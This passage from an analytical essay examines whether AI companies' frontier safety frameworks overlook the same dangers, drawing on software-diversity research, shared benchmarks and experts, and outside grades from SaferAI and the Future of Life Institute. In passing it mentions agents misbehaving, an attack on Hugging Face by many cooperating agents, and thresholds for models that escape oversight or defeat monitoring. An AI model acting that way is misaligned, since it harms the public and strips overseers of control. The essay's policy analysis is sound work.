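Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* showed that deliberately different methods could in theory miss the same dangers even less often than independent methods would. Suppose one company's method misses each danger in the first half of all dangers with probability 0.35 and each in the second half with probability 0.05, and another company's method does the reverse. Both then miss any given danger with probability 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175, less than half the 0.04 expected if their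 misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller (1989) also argued that different decisions during development make different behaviour likely. A company whose safety framework starts from catastrophes and one whose framework starts from capabilities could therefore be very useful to each other, if the two starting points lead them to overlook different things.

### Where the comparison with software fails

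Knight and Leveson could tell when an answer was wrong because they had a reference program. Nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so θ is unknown for any real danger. The arithmetic can therefore show how overlap arises but not how large it is.

The students were also told not to confer. AI developers read each other's frameworks and meet in the Frontier Model Forum, so their threat models probably overlap more than they would if the developers worked separately.

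A company can also leave out a danger on purpose. Unlike a programmer who forgets a case, OpenAI considered persuasion and decided that it didn't meet the company's criteria. The omission may still be a mistake, but another company's list won't correct it by drawing attention to the danger, because OpenAI already knows about it.

Each developer follows its own framework rather than a majority vote. A company that notices a new danger can warn all the others, so only one framework has to identify the danger for it to be discovered. But protecting the public requires every company to get it right for its own models, since any one that doesn't can harm the public. Using the earlier figures, two companies both miss a danger about 6 per cent of the time, but at least one of them misses it about 34 per cent of the time. Variety among frameworks therefore helps companies find dangers, but it is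 a poor safeguard unless they act on each other's findings.

### What the developers share

The students also worked from a shared specification, which the developers at first lacked. Until 2025 each company largely chose what its framework would cover. Signatories to the EU's Code now have the same four dangers to assess. This should reduce ordinary oversights, but if the Code omits something by mistake, every signatory's instructions have the same gap.

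The developers had been borrowing from each other well before that. OpenAI based its five tests partly on Meta's framework, and Shanghai AI Laboratory based its yellow lines on frameworks like Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Google DeepMind has described using "information shared through industry forums" to set its Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both changed what they borrowed, so such references don't show that a company copied without thinking. But two companies that use nearly the same tests to choose which dangers to cover are likely to reject some of the same ones.

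Some outside assessors also work with several companies. METR, which proposed the idea of such frameworks, has compared twelve of them, recorded misbehaviour by agents at all the major developers and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The contractor Irregular tests models for more than one developer. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, helped G42 write its framework and later graded it along with eleven others. An evaluator with several clients can spot a problem at one company and look for it at the next, but its staff also bring any blind spots they have to each client.

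#### Shared tests

Anthropic has used the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, and the Shanghai framework recommends it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use RAND's levels to describe security. Anterola and colleagues used a single simulated corporate network to compare models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shared tests and standards make results easier to compare, but agreement between two companies that use the same test is weaker evidence than it looks.

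The purest example of this problem comes from outside AI. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a system for processing a satellite catalogue, with two supposedly separate ways of checking its results. Both imported the same table of constants for interpreting each satellite's status, so any error in the table made both checks wrong in the same way, and no input could make them disagree about a status code. Knight and Leveson's students were less closely tied, because two of them could misread the same specification in different ways.

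The researchers found the errors during a second pass over the data, which they made because the findings "felt thin". Comparing the two results again would never have revealed the errors. One of the checks that worked was reading the catalogue's documentation, where its publisher defines every status value.

Developers that share a benchmark are in a slightly better position, because most of them also use other evidence. Anthropic scored its model on LAB-Bench but also ran trials with novices, which could reveal a practical difficulty that the benchmark leaves out. For biological weapons, evidence about what people can do in a laboratory is the closest equivalent to the catalogue's documentation, and it adds much more than a second company's score on the same questions.

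#### Shared experts

The *International AI Safety Report* brings together many of the people in this field. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. The writers included people from SaferAI, Apollo Research, Concordia AI and GovAI, and eight of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared were among the industry reviewers. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and close allies of the United States, nominated members of an advisory panel. The report covers manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, which closely match the EU's four dangers.

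A large group like this should think of more dangers than a single company's safety team. Its members also started with different views, since they included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about forecasts of catastrophe. And companies that read the same report can still write different lists, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when they treated manipulation differently. But if all these experts overlook something, few people outside the group know the subject well enough to notice.

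It is harder to show that ideas travelled with people who changed jobs. Dario Amodei founded Anthropic with a group of former OpenAI colleagues, but they left OpenAI before either company had a framework. This shared history could explain the two companies' similar general outlook, but not why two particular thresholds resemble each other. Showing more would require tracing the careers of the people who drafted each document.

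### Two sets of grades

Outside assessments are another way to look for common weaknesses. SaferAI's researchers graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving phrases such as "may consider" lower scores than firm promises. The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

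The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety tests, openness and treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the new rules that followed.

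The table shows the five companies that appear in both assessments.

| Developer | SaferAI's total score | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The rankings are similar, although Meta and Google DeepMind change places. Both sets of assessors complained about thresholds without numbers, a lack of independent audits, and uncertainty about who has the authority to stop a release.

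The assessors' agreement, like the developers', is less independent than it looks, and for much the same reasons. The index assesses frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI's study. One of SaferAI's researchers led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stuart Russell, who graded companies for the index, was a senior adviser on that report. Another of the index's reviewers, David Krueger, had been a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute. The assessors may well be right, but they have similar ideas about risk management, so their two sets of low grades shouldn't count as two entirely separate findings.

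SaferAI's scores also have limits. The researchers judged whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, and they ignored evidence from outside the frameworks. A company with careful staff and a vague document would therefore score badly. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite. They also acknowledge that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

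#### What the best parts add up to

The most useful figure for judging independence is 54 per cent, the score a company would get by combining the best provision from every framework. If all twelve frameworks had the same strengths and weaknesses, the combination would score no higher than Anthropic's 34 per cent, the highest of any single framework. It scores higher because the companies are good at different things. For example, Amazon has the most detailed security measures, and Meta scored highest for modelling how a risk could lead to harm.

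The industry's best provisions add up to 75 per cent on governance, so most of what a company needs there already exists somewhere, but they add up to only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. A company that copied all of its rivals' best provisions on risk would still lack most of what the researchers were looking for. Part of the shortfall may come from the researchers' demanding standard, since other industries had decades and many accidents in which to develop these practices.

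### What nearly everyone leaves out

The most worrying omission the frameworks share is a process for finding dangers they don't already list. No company scored above 10 per cent on this in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA suggested that their tests might reveal new risks, but none of the twelve companies described a deliberate search for new kinds of danger. Some may do more in practice than their frameworks describe. Anthropic had described open-ended testing of this kind in 2022, but describing past research doesn't commit it to continuing. The EU's Code has since begun to require such tests from its signatories, which could gradually fill the gap.

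Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring outside risks, such as attackers becoming more skilled or finding cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities. These changes could make a model more dangerous after its release even if its weights stay the same, and a company that tested only before release would not notice.

Companies also commonly scored poorly on safeguards against loss of control, with a median of 6 per cent. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum acceptable rate of successful jailbreaks. SaferAI also found that no company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI, for instance, specifies how many deaths count as severe harm, but not what probability of that harm it would accept.

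These are gaps in method, and outsiders can find them by comparing the frameworks with a textbook on risk management. A danger that the frameworks omit is much harder to find this way. The attack on Hugging Face revealed one, because none of the leading developers had written a threshold for a large group of agents working together. For that one danger, the attack served the same purpose as Knight and Leveson's reference program, giving outsiders something other than the frameworks to check them against. Learning this way means that harm happens first, and it works only for dangers that first appear in a survivable form.

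Military use may be another shared omission, with a different cause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. None of the nine lists of dangers compared earlier has a category for severe harm by an approved military customer. The companies have almost certainly noticed the subject, and may think it belongs in contracts and usage rules. Anthropic, for example, sets limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But all four also have a commercial reason not to treat a customer as a threat. Shared interests can lead companies to omit the same danger as easily as shared sources can, even if their staff have never read each other's work.

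### Why the frameworks differ

A difference between two frameworks is evidence of separate thinking only if it comes from a different view of the danger. It could also come from the company's products and how it releases them, the laws it was trying to satisfy, or accidents of drafting. The companies do little to clarify which cause applies. In SaferAI's study, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining why they had left dangers out.

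Meta's outcome-led method may well reflect independent thinking. Meta gave reasons for it, published scenarios for each catastrophe and kept the method through a major revision. The method also led to a different kind of omission. Because Meta started from catastrophes it could describe in advance, it at first left out loss of control, whose results are hard to foresee and which OpenAI and Google DeepMind already covered in some form. Littlewood had this sort of variety in mind, where one method is strong in an area where another is weak.

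Meta's old requirement that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe excused a model whenever a rival's could do the same. This suited Meta well, because it was releasing its main models as open weights at the time. Meta presented the requirement as a way to focus on real increases in risk, and may have believed this. But fourteen months later it dropped most of the requirement while keeping the same catastrophic outcomes, so the requirement was never essential to the method. Meta may have added loss of control because California's SB 53 covers it, though it could also have done so after watching its own models improve.

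Law explains little about the origin of Google DeepMind's misalignment levels. The company introduced them in February 2025, months before the EU finished its Code, although drafts were already circulating. Product policy doesn't explain them well either, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and chose other approaches. Google DeepMind most likely chose them because it thought a model's ability to escape oversight was the best thing to measure. Its repeated revisions suggest it was still working the problem out.

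The disappearance of Level 2 fits that explanation less well. Nothing in Google DeepMind's list of changes suggests that the company had stopped worrying about models that can defeat monitoring. It had never had a safeguard to offer at Level 2, so removing the level meant it would not have to admit that a model had reached a level it couldn't manage. It may also have dropped Level 2 because it was merging two domains. Outsiders can't tell which reason applied, because the company didn't explain the removal.

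Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is the weakest evidence that developers view the threats differently. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company dropped the category without resolving the question it had earlier deferred. But Anthropic still restricts access to its models' cyber capabilities, which it would not do if it thought the danger minor. It included cyber offence in its California framework for legal reasons, and may have left it out of its voluntary policy to keep that policy short.

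Anthropic may also have wanted flexibility. It dropped the category two months before Mythos Preview, and a threshold like OpenAI's would have required particular safeguards for that model. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models anyway, so there is no sign that it used the gap to release something dangerous.

OpenAI's decision to drop the persuasion category reflects, at least in part, a real disagreement about the danger, since persuasion fits the company's definition of severe harm poorly. But OpenAI's products give it another reason to drop the category. A good tutor or adviser sometimes changes people's minds, so a persuasion threshold could make ChatGPT less useful for ordinary tasks in a way that a biological threshold does not. If OpenAI had explained more fully how persuasion fails its criteria, it would be easier to separate the argument about the danger from the argument about the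 product.

If OpenAI had only overlooked the danger of manipulation, it would probably have added a measurable tier for it after the EU's Code covered it. The lack of one suggests that OpenAI still thinks about persuasion much as it did in 2025, and that the manipulation entry in its legal framework reflects the EU's view rather than its own.

The social risks in China's guidance have the most separate origin, but they come from a government-backed committee, TC260, rather than a company, so law and politics account for most of the difference. Some of the difference also exists because American companies address some social harms in usage rules, which a comparison of safety frameworks leaves out. The Future of Life Institute judged that the leading Chinese companies' grades largely reflected the regulations they operate under. Its reviewers called deferring entirely to government guidance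 "complete passivity" as a strategy for the most advanced systems. TC260's list may therefore add a new view of the dangers but offer little evidence of how Chinese developers think.

### Useful variety or convenient thresholds?

There is a good case for the present mixture. If biological weapons, cyberattacks and runaway AI research really are the most pressing dangers, competent teams should identify them separately. Doctors who read the same scan usually agree, and this doesn't prove that they copied each other. The frameworks can also be useful without being fully independent. The AI-written programs made two-thirds fewer mistakes in groups of three, even though they shared some failures. An industry with only one framework would probably lack either Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation or Anthropic's attention to subtle sabotage of safety research.

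The case against is that a vague or unusual threshold also constrains a company less. Anterola and colleagues argue that when nobody can compare two thresholds, a company can justify the release it wants while claiming to be as careful as its competitors.

xAI offers an awkward example. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits, according to a footnote in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. The order of events doesn't prove why xAI removed them. It could have concluded that the tests were poor measures of danger. But a company that moves a threshold just after its own model has passed it needs to give a very good reason, or outsiders will reasonably assume the convenient one.

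If the differences came from honest disagreement about the evidence, revisions would probably go in both directions, whereas if convenience were the main cause, they would mostly make things easier for the company. The record is mixed, but it leans towards convenience on the most burdensome commitment, which is to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to do so. Competition can explain why four companies did this within a fairly short time, but new evidence about biology or hacking can't easily explain it. Revisions to the list of dangers covered look more like learning. Meta added loss of control and lowered its bar for a dangerous contribution, and Google DeepMind added manipulation and gave its misalignment level real consequences.

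Anterola and colleagues would set a common minimum that every company must meet and may exceed. This would make it much harder for a company to pick a threshold because it is easy to meet, but it would also give the whole industry one more shared test, including any errors in its design. If their simulated network leaves out an important kind of attack, every company could pass and every regulator could be wrongly reassured because of the same omission. Companies would therefore still need their own lists and tests above the minimum, and would have to keep looking for dangers the common test had missed.
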